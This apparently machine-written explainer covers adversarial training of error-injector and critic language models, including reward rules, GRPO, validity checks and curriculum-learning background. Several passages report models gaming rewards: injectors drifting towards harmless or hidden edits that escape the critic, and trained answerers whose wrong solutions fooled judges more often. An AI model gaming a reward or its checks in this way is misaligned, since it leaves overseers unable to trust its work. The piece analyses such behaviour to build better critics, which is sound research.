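# Rewarding Error Injectors for Flaws That Critics Catch About Half the Time

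## What are error injectors, critics and detection rates?

An error injector is a language model trained to plant flaws in correct work or to write new work that contains a flaw. A critic is a model that examines work and reports whether it is flawed, and sometimes where. Developers train the two together to produce a useful critic, which practices on the injector's work and learns to find the flaws in it.

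Critics matter because much of language model training relies on people judging whether an answer is good, which gets harder as answers become longer and more technical. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced contractors reviewed code for OpenAI. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example, but critic models caught substantially more of the planted bugs.

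The injector learns from a reward, a number that a rule assigns to each flaw it produces, and the rule affects what kind of flaw it learns to plant. One possible rule gives the highest reward to flaws that the critic never catches. Another gives the highest reward to flaws that the critic catches on some attempts and misses on others, so that the critic practices on flaws near the limit of its ability.

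### Why train on planted flaws?

To train a critic, developers need examples of work labelled as flawed or correct. They can use mistakes that models make unprompted, but somebody has to find those mistakes first. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a test set this way in *Hard2Verify*. Mathematics experts spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to competition problems, or roughly a quarter of an hour per step. They judged 58% of the steps correct, so much of that time went on checking steps that had no errors. Training sets are usually much larger. *ProofVerifier* (2026) estimates at least 1,200 hours for labelling some 20,000 proofs entirely by hand.

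Labels also go out of date. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to check steps of mathematical reasoning. They point out that annotations of one model's mistakes may not suit the next model, which makes different mistakes.

When a model plants a flaw by altering one step of a correct solution, the developer knows where the flaw is before anyone looks for it. The alteration can be tiny. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge machine-checkable proofs, includes a short proof that n + 0 = n in which the only change is the name of the cited lemma. The altered version cites a lemma that proves 0 + n = n instead.

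A known flaw also makes human judgments more reliable. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they had a planted bug and a written description of it to compare against. In the team's automated evaluations, critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both natural and planted bugs.

*ProofVerifier* reduced the human work in another way. Three language models judged each proof five times in total, and people audited samples of the results, which took them under 100 hours. In the batches that passed the audit, the labels agreed with human judgments 94.3% of the time on average. But if all the judging models overlook a flaw, the proof will probably be labeled "correct", and these are the flaws for which a better critic would be most useful. Planted flaws avoid that problem but may not resemble the mistakes models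 make on their own. Pandit and colleagues raise this objection to benchmarks built by injection, and McAleese and colleagues found that the planted bugs in their data were more severe on average than naturally occurring ones and harder for people to spot.

### One round, step by step

A round is one cycle in which developers train the injector against the current critic and then train the critic on the new flaws. Take a correct ten-line Python function that looks for an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it:

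```
def find(items, target):
    lo, hi = 0, len(items) - 1
    while lo <= hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if items[mid] == target: return mid
        if items[mid] < target:
            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid - 1
    return -1
```

The injector receives this function with an instruction to introduce a subtle error. Suppose it changes `<=` to `<` in the third line. The altered function still runs and often gives the right answer. For example, it finds the middle item in a list of three. But whenever the search narrows to a single position, the function reports that the item is missing without checking that position.

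The next step is the validity check, which tests, independently of the critic, whether the planted flaw is really a flaw. For this function, it is enough to search for 4 in a list that contains only 4. The original returns position 0, and the altered version returns −1, meaning "not found". The check is necessary because an injector can also produce a harmless edit. If it had rewritten the fourth line as `mid = lo + (hi - lo) // 2`, the function would still behave the same way. A critic that reported no error would be right, but without the check, the edit would be counted as a flaw the critic missed.

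The check takes more work on larger tasks. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to plant bugs in whole code repositories. They require a minimum number of tests to pass before the edit and fail after it, then undo the edit one file at a time to confirm that every altered file contributes to the failure.

Mathematical reasoning has no test suite, so Chen and colleagues have a model finish the solution repeatedly from both the original step and the altered one. They accept the flaw only if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses an injector that writes answers a source document does not support. The method accepts an answer if it omits the known correct answer or introduces names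 found in neither the document nor the question. Both methods infer the flaw from its usual signs, so they can miss real flaws and accept false ones. For instance, a model may recover from a real error, or fail after a correct but confusing step.

Once the flaw has passed the check, the critic examines the altered function K times. A language model's output is partly random, so its verdict on the same code can vary between attempts. The detection rate, written d, is the probability that the current critic catches this flaw, and the share of the K attempts that catch it is an estimate of d. Yang and colleagues use K = 10, so if the critic notices the faulty comparison in four attempts, the estimate is 0.4. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. For example, a flaw with a true detection rate of 0.1 escapes all ten about 35% of the time. Further training of the critic will also change the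 detection rate.

Systems differ in what they count as a catch. Yang and colleagues reward their critic for saying that a flawed answer contains an error, even if it doesn't identify the error, whereas McAleese and colleagues checked whether a critique pointed out the particular bug that the contractor had planted. If the critic doesn't have to identify the error, it can catch every flaw by calling everything flawed. Developers therefore mix in flawless work to measure the false-alarm rate, which is the share of flawless work that the critic reports as flawed. Yang and colleagues train on a balanced mix of flawed and flawless answers.

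The round ends with two updates. Yang and colleagues first hold the critic fixed and train the injector, rewarding it based on each flaw's detection rate. They then hold the improved injector fixed, use it to produce new flaws, and train the critic on those. The next round starts with a better critic, and many of the old flaws are too easy for it.

Some systems of this type have no critic. In the work of Wei and colleagues, the second model has to repair the planted bug, and the solve rate, which is the share of attempts that fix the bug completely, replaces the detection rate. A critic must first determine whether there is a flaw at all. The repairing model can skip this step because it starts with tests that specify the correct behavior. Results on repair are therefore only indirect evidence about critics.

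### How models learn from sampled attempts

Both updates typically use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, a rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The model doesn't need correct answers to copy, which suits the injector in particular because no ready collection of ideal flaws exists.

A raw reward is hard to interpret on its own. A reward of 0.5 is good if the other attempts earned 0.1 and poor if they earned 0.9. A common older method trains an additional network to predict what reward to expect. (The reinforcement learning literature calls this network a "critic" too, but it has nothing to do with critics that look for flaws.) Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without the extra network. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that proposed it, a model makes a group of attempts at the same mathematical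 question, 64 of them in the main experiment, and the group's average reward becomes the standard of comparison. Each attempt receives a score known as its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far the model can move from its earlier behavior.

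Each of the critic's ten attempts at the altered search function earns a reward of 1 for a catch or 0 for a miss. Four catches give a group average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each catch then has an advantage of about +1.2 and each miss about −0.8, so training strengthens the reasoning that led to the catches. If all ten attempts had missed the flaw, or all ten had caught it, every reward would equal the average, every advantage would be zero, and the critic would learn nothing from this example. *RePO* (2025) describes this loss of signal as a limitation of GRPO on tasks that are too easy or too hard, and it is one reason to want flaws of intermediate difficulty.

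For the injector, the group consists of several different edits to the same function, and each edit earns a reward based on its own detection rate. Eight candidate edits with ten critic attempts each require eighty critic runs for a single ten-line function, before the critic has had any training of its own. This is a practical reason to keep K small, even though a small K makes the estimates of d noisy.

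### Three ways to reward the injector

Developers still have to choose the rule that turns a detection rate into a reward. The table below compares three rules for flaws that have passed the validity check.

Under a zero-sum reward, the injector gains what the critic loses. The table follows Chen and colleagues in giving the injector +1 when the critic misses the flaw and −1 when the critic catches it, averaged here over ten attempts. An intermediate-detection reward is low when the critic always or never catches the flaw and highest in between. The table uses the rule of Yang and colleagues, which gives 0 for a flaw that the critic never catches and 1 − d otherwise. A validity-only reward gives 1 for any real flaw, regardless of whether the critic catches it.

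| Reward rule | Caught 0 of 10 times | Caught 5 of 10 times | Caught 10 of 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Intermediate-detection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Validity only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows use different scales, but this makes little difference under GRPO, which subtracts the group average and divides by the spread, so training depends mainly on how the rewards within a group compare. The zero-sum rule gives the highest reward to the flaw that the critic never catches, which pushes the injector towards flaws the critic can't catch. The intermediate-detection rule rewards that same flaw no more than one the critic always catches. The validity-only rule gives these flaws the same reward, so the injector can learn to make real flaws but gets no information about how hard they are to find.

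A rule that favors intermediate detection rates can give its highest reward at a rate other than one half. Under the rule of Yang and colleagues, a flaw that the critic catches once in ten attempts earns 0.9, while a flaw it catches five times in ten earns 0.5. Other formulas peak at other rates.

The validity check matters most under the zero-sum rule. Without it, the injector would earn the maximum reward for the harmless rewrite of the fourth line, because a competent critic would never report it. Chen and colleagues therefore give their injector a negative reward for any edit that fails the check.

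### OpenAI's tampering procedure for CriticGPT

An early version of the idea used people as the injectors. To train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, a step they called tampering. The contractors then explained each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They also had to confirm that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three samples. McAleese and colleagues updated that model twice during the project, so the critic that had to miss the bug was ChatGPT for some bugs and an early CriticGPT for others.

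The contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one drawn from the contractor's own explanation. These rankings helped train a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings, and CriticGPT learned from that model's scores through reinforcement learning.

The one-in-three rule discouraged bugs with a high detection rate but set no lower limit on that rate. If a critic catches a bug with probability d on each sample, it catches the bug in all three samples with probability d³. A bug with d = 0.9 therefore fails the test about 73% of the time, a bug with d = 0.5 fails about 12% of the time, and a bug that the critic can never catch always passes. The team did not strictly enforce the rule, but they report that checking bugs against a critic made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for the researchers and for the critic models.

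A bug the critic couldn't find was probably less of a waste here than under GRPO. The ranking included the contractor's explanation of the bug, so the reward model was trained on at least one critique that identified it, even when no model-written critique did. An automated injector that only plants flaws doesn't provide such an explanation.

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert errors as a natural next step, since these errors could plausibly be more like the ones an assistant makes on its own. The following year, Chen and colleagues trained a model to insert errors in mathematical reasoning, using a zero-sum reward.

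## What happens when the injector is paid most for never being caught?

A zero-sum reward is a natural choice for training two opponents. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at Go by playing against itself, with one side's win being the other's loss, and Chen and colleagues cite it as a precedent. The reward also adapts without tuning. Once the critic learns to find one kind of flaw, the injector no longer earns a reward for it and does better by finding another.

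A critic has trouble learning from flaws it never catches, and the injector's easiest way to avoid being caught may be to plant a flaw that nobody could find, or no flaw at all. Three systems for mathematical reasoning reward the injector most for undetected flaws, so their results give some idea of how serious these problems are.

### Three versions of the reward

Chen and colleagues pay their injector +1 for a real flaw that escapes the critic and −1 for anything else.

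Zou, Wei and colleagues, in *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, have the injector write a complete wrong answer to a question. The critic compares this answer with a reference answer and writes a report on any errors. A third model, which doesn't train, then uses the report to attempt a correction. The validity check is whether the injector's answer really is wrong, judged against the reference. Every reward in the system has the same form:

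reward = max(main, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4 × secondary)

The injector's reward depends mainly on whether the answer is wrong, and secondarily on how badly the diagnosis and the correction fail. If the answer also meets the format and length requirements, a flaw that survives both earns about 0.99. A flaw that the critic catches and the third model corrects earns about 0.61, and a right answer earns at most 0.05.

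*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a process reward model, a critic that judges a solution one step at a time. The injector gets +1 for a real flaw that the critic misses, 0 for one that it catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. The paper calls the game general-sum rather than zero-sum because the two models' rewards don't always cancel, but for real flaws the injector gains only when the critic loses.

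| System | Real flaw, missed | Real flaw, caught | Not a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Zou and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.05 or less |
| Juneja and colleagues | +1 | 0 | −1 |

A real flaw with detection rate d therefore earns 1 − 2d on average in the first system, roughly 0.99 − 0.38d in the second and 1 − d in the third. All three are highest at d = 0.

Juneja and colleagues check validity with rules instead of a language model's judgment. The altered step must stay close to the original and be between half and twice its length. The check then compares the formulas in the two steps symbolically, evaluates them at sample values, and looks for problems such as division by zero, inconsistent units or a theorem whose conditions don't hold.

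### What the critics learned

Chen and colleagues tested their critic on ProcessBench, a collection of solution steps that people have labeled as correct or incorrect. The critic's accuracy on an even mix of the two rose from 70.8% before self-play to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two.

The critic became more accurate overall on two other test sets, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. On PRM800K, its false-alarm rate fell from 32.2% to 25.2%, while its catch rate for incorrect steps rose slightly, from 74.2% to 76.9%. On DeltaBench, which contains longer chains of reasoning, its false-alarm rate fell from 54.1% to 31.8%, but its catch rate also fell, from 64.0% to 52.8%. The critic still helped Qwen2.5-32B solve problems, raising its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 78.0% to 83.0% when the model rewrote any step that the critic rejected.

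Zou and colleagues had five models try to correct planted errors, once with the model's own diagnosis and once with the trained critic's. The critic's reports raised the success rate by 16.8 to 31.4 percentage points, with GPT-4o going from 35.6% to 67.0%. But the system's own injector planted all the errors, so the test shows little about mistakes that models make unprompted. The critic also had access to the reference answer during training. A report written with the answer in view could reveal it, and the correction would then succeed even if the report explained the error badly. When GPT-4o compared the two diagnoses on 94 problems, it rated most of the comparisons as ties.

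Juneja and colleagues used their critic to guide four solver models through five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest earlier method they tested, which trains a process reward model on data from a tree search. But their individual scores give an average gain of 2.3 points when each solver and benchmark has equal weight. The two averages reported for the solver Gemma-3-27B must also contain a mistake, because they differ by 12.6 points while the largest gap on any single benchmark is 6.4.

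The gain is still fairly consistent, since the new critic did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons. The gain averaged about 5 points on OlympiadBench, but on MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training data, the new critic did slightly worse than ReST-MCTS.

### When every attempt misses the flaw

Under GRPO, the critic learns nothing from a flaw it misses in every attempt in a group. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem on a repair task. Its injector replaces a short passage of a correct solution with a misleading one and earns a reward if the solver then reaches a wrong answer. At first the solver almost never recovered, so many groups contained no success to reinforce.

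Sampling more attempts can help, but it takes a lot of compute. If the solver recovers 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 8% of the time, and a 50% chance takes 69 attempts. Li and colleagues instead show the model the original passage and the corrupted one and have it write a repair. They then train it to produce that repair from the corrupted version alone. A critic could probably learn in a similar way whenever the injector edits correct work, because the developer still has the original.

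Chen and colleagues' injector never became strong enough to cause this problem on a large scale. Before self-play, the initial critic missed 20.6% of the injector's valid flaws. The figure was 32.5% after one round and 30.3% after two. The critic usually caught the planted flaws, but these are averages, so some individual flaws may have escaped every time.

Chen and colleagues got their worst result from flaws that were too easy to catch. After the first round, the injector fooled the improved critic only 13.2% of the time, and adding flaws from this contest to the training data lowered the critic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. They then matched the same injector against the older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training on those flaws instead produced the final accuracy of 77.7%. They suggest that the more lopsided contest left the critic with little new to learn and may have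 caused overfitting.

*Seirênes* (2026) deals with a similar imbalance in question answering, where an adversary writes misleading hints. The adversary's reward is how much the hint lowers the solver's success rate. If the solver always answers a question correctly without a hint, a hint that fails to mislead it earns zero instead of a penalty.

Chen and colleagues' training method also partly protects the critic from flaws that are too hard. They sample four critiques of each flaw and pair correct critiques with incorrect ones. A flaw that all four critiques miss can't form a pair, so the paired data contain only flaws that the critic sometimes catches and exclude those that always escape, which earn the injector the most reward. Pairing gave 76.8% accuracy in the first round, compared with 75.0% without it.

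Their training rule differs from GRPO as well. It compares each attempt with the average reward over all samples, so a miss counts against the critic even if every attempt at that flaw was a miss. This discourages the wrong critique without providing an example of a right one, and the critic can respond by reporting errors more often. On PRM800K, the false-alarm rate rose from 32.2% to 40.6% after the first round before falling in the second, although on DeltaBench it fell in the first round. Chen and colleagues include correct steps in the training data, which penalizes indiscriminate reporting.

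Zou and colleagues use GRPO and train the critic on whichever of eight wrong answers gave the injector the highest reward. The choice is based on only one diagnosis of each answer, so although it seems likely to select flaws that are too hard, the highest-reward flaw may have escaped detection just once. The critic then makes eight new attempts. With a detection rate of 50%, all eight miss the flaw 0.4% of the time, but with a detection rate of 10%, they all miss it 43% of the time.

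The formula's minimum of 0.05 is meant to preserve a learning signal when the main goal fails, but it only partly does so for the critic. A wrong diagnosis earns 0.05 if the third model corrects the answer anyway and 0.03 if it doesn't. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so this 0.02 difference affects training as strongly as a difference between 0 and 1 would. The critic may therefore learn from lucky corrections, and if every correction fails, it learns nothing. Eight wrong diagnoses in a row are probably uncommon, though, because the critic has access to the reference answer.

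Juneja and colleagues' critic has an easier task because it only judges whether a step is correct or incorrect. They use PPO, which compares rewards with an additional network's predictions instead of a group average. When the critic wrongly accepts a step and earns less than predicted, training makes "correct" a less likely verdict and therefore "incorrect" a more likely one. A critic that has to explain the flaw benefits less, because there are many wrong explanations it could give instead.

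### Flaws that nobody can find and edits that aren't flaws

A critic can't detect some flaws from the material it receives. Suppose an injector changes the tax rate in a payroll program, and nothing in the critic's input gives the correct rate. A test suite would confirm that the flaw is real, but the critic could only guess. A zero-sum scheme would give the injector the full reward for every such edit. The three systems provide little evidence of how often this happens, because a critic can usually check a step of mathematics from the problem and the steps before it.

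A flaw can also go uncaught every time even though a better critic could find it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), models answered mathematics questions and earned rewards when a judge approved their answers without seeing the correct ones. In an audit of 128 examples, a fixed copy of the original judge accepted 44% to 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% to 93% after one iteration. The number of wrong answers barely changed. The mistakes were ordinary arithmetic errors in tidy solutions, and judges from other model families accepted them too. Judges from all three families newly accepted 255 answers, 117 of which all three had rejected before the training. These models weren't trained to plant errors, and the fixed judge couldn't adapt. Still, the result suggests that stronger injectors may avoid detection more often than Chen and colleagues' injector, which had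 only modest success.

The clearest evidence that injectors drift towards edits that aren't flaws comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They removed edits that failed the validity check from the injector's training data, leaving only real flaws that had escaped or been caught. The share of the injector's edits that were valid fell from 21.5% before self-play to 12.1%. The full method, which penalizes invalid edits, raised the share to 33.6% by the end. Training the injector only to escape the critic made it worse at producing real flaws, even though it was never rewarded for a harmless edit.

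Even with a penalty, the validity check has to be accurate, and more so as the critic improves. Suppose the check wrongly accepts a fraction f of harmless edits and the critic never reports them. Under the rule of Chen and colleagues, a harmless edit then earns an average reward of 2f − 1. A real flaw that always passes the check earns 1 − 2d on average, where d is the chance that the critic catches it, so harmless edits earn more whenever f is greater than 1 − d. The improved critic caught about 87% of the injector's flaws, so against it harmless edits would earn more if the check accepted more than about 13% of them.

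Juneja and colleagues use a milder reward, in which a real flaw that the critic catches still earns more than an edit that fails the check. Under the same assumptions, harmless edits earn more than real flaws only if f is greater than 1 − d/2, or about 57% for a critic that catches 87% of flaws. This seems an easy improvement on the strict zero-sum rule.

In one example from Juneja and colleagues, the injector's errors became subtler without becoming impossible to find. The problem involves a die whose faces change after the first roll, depending on whether the result is odd or even. Early in training, the injector miscounted the odd faces. Later it misread the rule for changing them, and by step 3,000 it took a plain average of the probabilities in the two cases, even though one case was twice as likely.

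The critic still missed some kinds of error. For instance, it accepted a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms don't alternate in sign. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their injector rarely produced such errors, so the critic had little practice finding them.

Zou and colleagues found an advantage in training an injector against a critic that adapts. Their validity check covers only the final answer, so an injector can pass it by solving the problem correctly and then changing the final number. An injector trained without an opponent did this in 31.9% of its responses. One trained against a separate rating model left obvious clues or explicit mistakes in 94.6% of its responses. In the full system, 92.6% of responses had neither fault.

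If the injector were instead paid most for flaws that critics catch about half the time, its answers would still need to be checked for real flaws. Yang and colleagues describe how their injector could earn high rewards with answers that were faithful to the source.

### Keeping the two models in balance

Two models that train against each other can also fall into a cycle of undoing each other's latest gains. Juneja and colleagues update one model for five training steps while the other stays fixed, then switch. Half of the critic's training examples are correct steps. The other half are flaws from current and earlier versions of the injector, which helps the critic remember how to find the older flaws.

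They also add a penalty to each model's objective for moving far from its starting behavior, and an entropy bonus that rewards variety in its outputs. Each update also takes the previous gradient into account, a technique called optimistic gradient descent-ascent that dampens cycling. In their tests with the solver GPT-OSS-20B, removing the entropy bonus lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 91.0% to 86.4%. Removing the optimistic updates as well lowered it to 83.6%, and the system did worse than ReST-MCTS on all three benchmarks in the test.

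Juneja and colleagues also prove that the penalty for moving away from the starting behavior prevents the injector's ideal strategy from collapsing onto a few edits, because every possible edit keeps some probability, but this guarantee is weak in practice. Under their formula, with both added terms at the strengths used in training, an edit that always escapes becomes tens of billions of times more likely, relative to its starting odds, than one the critic catches half the time. They also say they don't claim that training reaches the equilibrium in their proofs. The experiments are better evidence than the proofs that regularization helps.

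All three systems produced better critics by their own main measures, so zero-sum training can work, at least on mathematics and with injectors of this strength. The case for rewarding partial detection therefore depends on showing that it works better than zero-sum training. That requires experiments that change only the injector's reward and keep the models, the validity check and the training budget the same. None of the three papers includes such an experiment.

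## What did earlier curriculum research learn from intermediate success and learning progress?

The idea of rewarding partial detection grew out of research on curricula. A curriculum is a set of training tasks, and researchers used to choose by hand which one a learner should practice next. They started the learner on easy tasks and moved it to harder ones once its score passed a threshold. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) notes that this method requires the researcher to order the tasks by difficulty, decide what counts as mastery, and keep mixing in old tasks so that the learner doesn't forget them.

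Around 2017, several groups automated the choice of training tasks. Some selected tasks by success rate, preferring tasks the learner sometimes completed and sometimes failed. Others selected tasks by learning progress, the change in the learner's performance on a task over recent training. For a critic, the success rate corresponds to the detection rate d, and learning progress to the change in d during training. These experiments used simulated robots, mazes and small networks learning arithmetic, so they are only indirect evidence about critics.

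### Goals of intermediate difficulty

In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) wanted to train a simulated robot to reach any requested position in its surroundings. The robot receives a reward of 1 if it gets close enough to the goal within a time limit and 0 otherwise. An untrained robot almost never reaches a distant goal, so it learns nothing from most goals chosen at random. A critic likewise learns nothing from flaws that it misses in every attempt.

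They therefore train the robot on "goals of intermediate difficulty". If R(g) is the probability that the robot, at its current level of skill, reaches goal g, the goal qualifies when

R_min ≤ R(g) ≤ R_max

with R_min = 0.1 and R_max = 0.9 in all their experiments. The lower bound ensures that the robot has some successes to learn from, and the upper bound stops it from practicing what it can already do. As the robot improves, different goals qualify.

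The exact bounds hardly matter because most goals received at most four attempts, so any goal with a mixed record had a measured success rate between 0.25 and 0.75. In practice, a goal qualified if the robot reached it at least once and failed at least once. A group of critic attempts must also include both a success and a failure to give a learning signal under GRPO. With so few attempts, goals whose true success rates fall outside the band can also qualify. A goal with a true success rate of 0.5 gives a mixed record in four attempts about 88% of the time, compared with 34% for a rate of 0.1 and about 8% for a rate of 0.02.

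Trying every position to find suitable goals would take too long, so a second network, the generator, proposes candidates. It trains alongside a third network, the discriminator, in an arrangement adapted from generative adversarial networks, which gives the method its name, Goal GAN. In each iteration, the robot trains on about 200 goals from the generator and 100 from a store of earlier goals, which help it retain old skills. Each goal is then labeled suitable if its success rate fell within the band and unsuitable otherwise. The discriminator learns to output 1 for suitable goals and −1 for both unsuitable goals and the generator's latest proposals. The generator learns to produce goals that score 0, the midpoint, where the discriminator can't distinguish them from suitable ones.

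The generator is not rewarded when the robot fails. A goal that the robot never reaches is a negative example for the generator, whereas a zero-sum reward would score it highest.

Florensa and colleagues tested the method on a four-legged robot with eight joints, in an open area and in a U-shaped maze. Averaged over ten runs, the robot learned faster than with random goals or with two earlier methods for choosing goals. Only about 20% of the generated goals fell within the band, but the robot did nearly as well as with a far less efficient procedure that sampled goals at random and kept only the suitable ones. When they trained the generator on all attempted goals and ignored the labels, the robot learned more slowly.

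They also replaced the robot with a moving point in a maze with several branching paths. The average success rate over all reachable positions rose from 1.4% at the first iteration to 53% at the tenth, 78% at the thirtieth and 98% at the hundredth.

### Later tests of the success band

These results don't show which success rate between 0.1 and 0.9 is best. Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023) tested this more directly in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to predict the agent's chance of reaching each goal, then favored goals near a chosen level of predicted success. They compared five levels in four mazes, with four runs in each. Medium and hard targets worked best, while very easy targets worked worst, followed by very hard ones. Their medium target corresponds to a predicted success rate near one half,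 and they suspect that the best difficulty is between medium and hard. This supports a target at or somewhat below one half, at least for maze navigation.

Castanet and colleagues also replaced their smooth curve, which peaks near one half, with a band from 0.3 to 0.7 that treats all goals inside it alike. The agent then mastered fewer goals. But their method moves candidate goals uphill along the curve, and a flat band has almost no slope to follow, so the result may reflect the search procedure more than the value of the goals. An injector trained with GRPO would have a related problem, because a flat band gives it no signal when the edits in a group are all inside the band or all outside it.

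Three papers, each presenting a rival method, found that Goal GAN often proposed goals outside its target band. In *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) found that it tended to propose goals that were too easy when an agent had to find or create particular colors in a three-dimensional room. *It Takes Four to Tango* (2022) found that in a simple navigation task the goals clustered along the borders of the space, where they were hard to reach. Castanet and colleagues report unstable training and goals outside the maze.

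Racanière and colleagues suspect that their version went wrong because most of the colors it could ask for were impossible to produce in the room. The discriminator may have used most of its capacity to separate possible goals from impossible ones, leaving little for judging difficulty. Their own method treats validity and feasibility separately. A goal is valid if some agent could achieve it, and its feasibility is the probability that the current agent will. They also encourage coverage, meaning variety among the goals. They ask for goals at feasibility levels drawn evenly from 0 to 1 instead of aiming for a band.

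These properties all apply to flaws too. A flaw should be real and possible to find (validity), its detection rate should suit the current critic (feasibility), and the injector shouldn't keep planting the same one (coverage). In the hardest color task, the agent did substantially worse when Racanière and colleagues removed any of the three corresponding parts of the training objective. In a grid world where the agent combines objects to make new ones, it needed the validity and coverage parts, but the feasibility part only made the results more consistent. Choosing the right difficulty may therefore matter less than keeping tasks valid and varied.

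Their method also needs fewer attempts, because its "judge" network generalizes from similar goals and can learn to predict feasibility from a single attempt at each one. A network that predicted detection rates could let an injector's developer skip some of the repeated critic runs, if its predictions stayed accurate as the critic improved.

### Measuring what the learner gains

A middling success rate doesn't guarantee that the learner can improve. In the earlier payroll example, a critic that can only guess at the tax rate might report an error half the time indefinitely. Its detection rate would look ideal, but there would be nothing to learn. Learning progress stays at zero for such tasks, which the survey *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (2020) identifies as an advantage. Using learning progress also avoids having to decide which success rates count as intermediate.

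*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) treats the choice of task as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines whose unknown payouts change over time. The reward for choosing a task is based on how much the network learns from it. At each step, the algorithm picks a task, trains the network on a batch of examples from it, and measures the progress. It divides the progress by the processing time, so the network has to learn more from slow tasks to get the same reward, and rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. The algorithm chooses tasks with higher rewards more often, but makes 5% of its choices at random in case another task has become more useful.

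The loss-driven measures of progress use the network's loss L, which measures its prediction error. If θ stands for the network's weights before it trains on a batch x, and θ′ for its weights afterwards, then

prediction gain = L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′)

Prediction gain compares the network's loss on the same batch before and after training, so the gain can come from memorizing those examples. Graves and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the average prediction gain equals the true learning progress plus a term for how much the training signal varies between batches. A task with erratic examples therefore looks more useful than it is. To correct this, they propose self prediction gain, which measures the change in loss on a fresh batch from the same task. It is correct on average but noisier. Other versions measure the gain on the final target task or on a task drawn at random from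 the full set of tasks.

Complexity-driven measures are based on the network's weights instead of its errors. Under the principle of minimum description length, a model should store more information only if doing so shortens the description of the data by a greater amount. A rise in complexity is therefore a sign that the network has found a pattern worth keeping. In the main version, the network has a probability distribution over its weights, and its complexity is the divergence between this distribution and a simpler reference distribution. The complexity gain is the increase in that divergence after one training update.

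Graves and colleagues tested the measures on a task in which a network reads a random sequence and repeats it a given number of times. Sequence length and number of repeats each ran from 1 to 13, giving 169 tasks. When tasks were chosen by an approximate form of the complexity gain, the network learned the hardest task about twice as fast as when they were chosen at random. A network trained only on the hardest task never learned it. On 20 kinds of simple questions about short stories, prediction gain worked best and clearly beat random choice.

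But several of the other measures did worse than random choice on the repetition task, and Graves and colleagues call random choice "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They suggest that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest dominate its updates even when it trains on all tasks equally. If the same is true of critics, a varied supply of real flaws may already provide much of the benefit of targeting a particular detection rate. A reward based only on validity is therefore a useful comparison for any rule that favors partial detection.

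### Following the slope

Matiisen and colleagues estimate progress from scores alone. A "teacher" algorithm picks a task, and a "student" network trains on it and returns a score. In one version, the teacher stores the last K scores for each task, with K = 10 in their arithmetic experiments, and fits a straight line to them. If xᵢ is the score at time tᵢ, and t̄ and x̄ are the averages, the slope of the line is

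slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(xᵢ − x̄) ÷ Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

The teacher smooths the slope with a moving average, Q, which it updates to 0.1 × slope + 0.9 × Q. One selection rule picks a random task 10% of the time and otherwise picks the task with the largest absolute value of Q.

The table illustrates the method for a critic that practices on two categories of code flaw, wrong comparisons and swapped variables. It gives invented detection rates from five successive measurements of each category.

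| Category | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong comparison | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| Swapped variables | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 | −0.03 |

For wrong comparisons, the average time is 3 and the average score is 0.40. The numerator is 0.20 + 0.06 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.50 and the denominator is 10, so the slope is 0.05. If Q starts at zero, one update gives 0.005 for wrong comparisons and −0.003 for swapped variables. The teacher therefore picks wrong comparisons 95% of the time, which is the 90% plus half of the 10% chosen at random.

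Suppose the critic later levels off at 0.90 on wrong comparisons, and Q for that category falls towards zero. Swapped variables now have the larger absolute Q, so the teacher returns to them and the critic relearns what it was forgetting. If the teacher used signed Q instead, zero progress would still rank above negative progress, and the critic would go on forgetting.

Matiisen and colleagues found that using the absolute value of learning progress helped almost all their algorithms. When they trained a network to add nine-digit numbers, the versions that used it beat the best known hand-made schedule. But when they varied the lengths of the two numbers separately, a hand-made schedule was hard to beat and random choice was competitive. These results are averages over only three runs.

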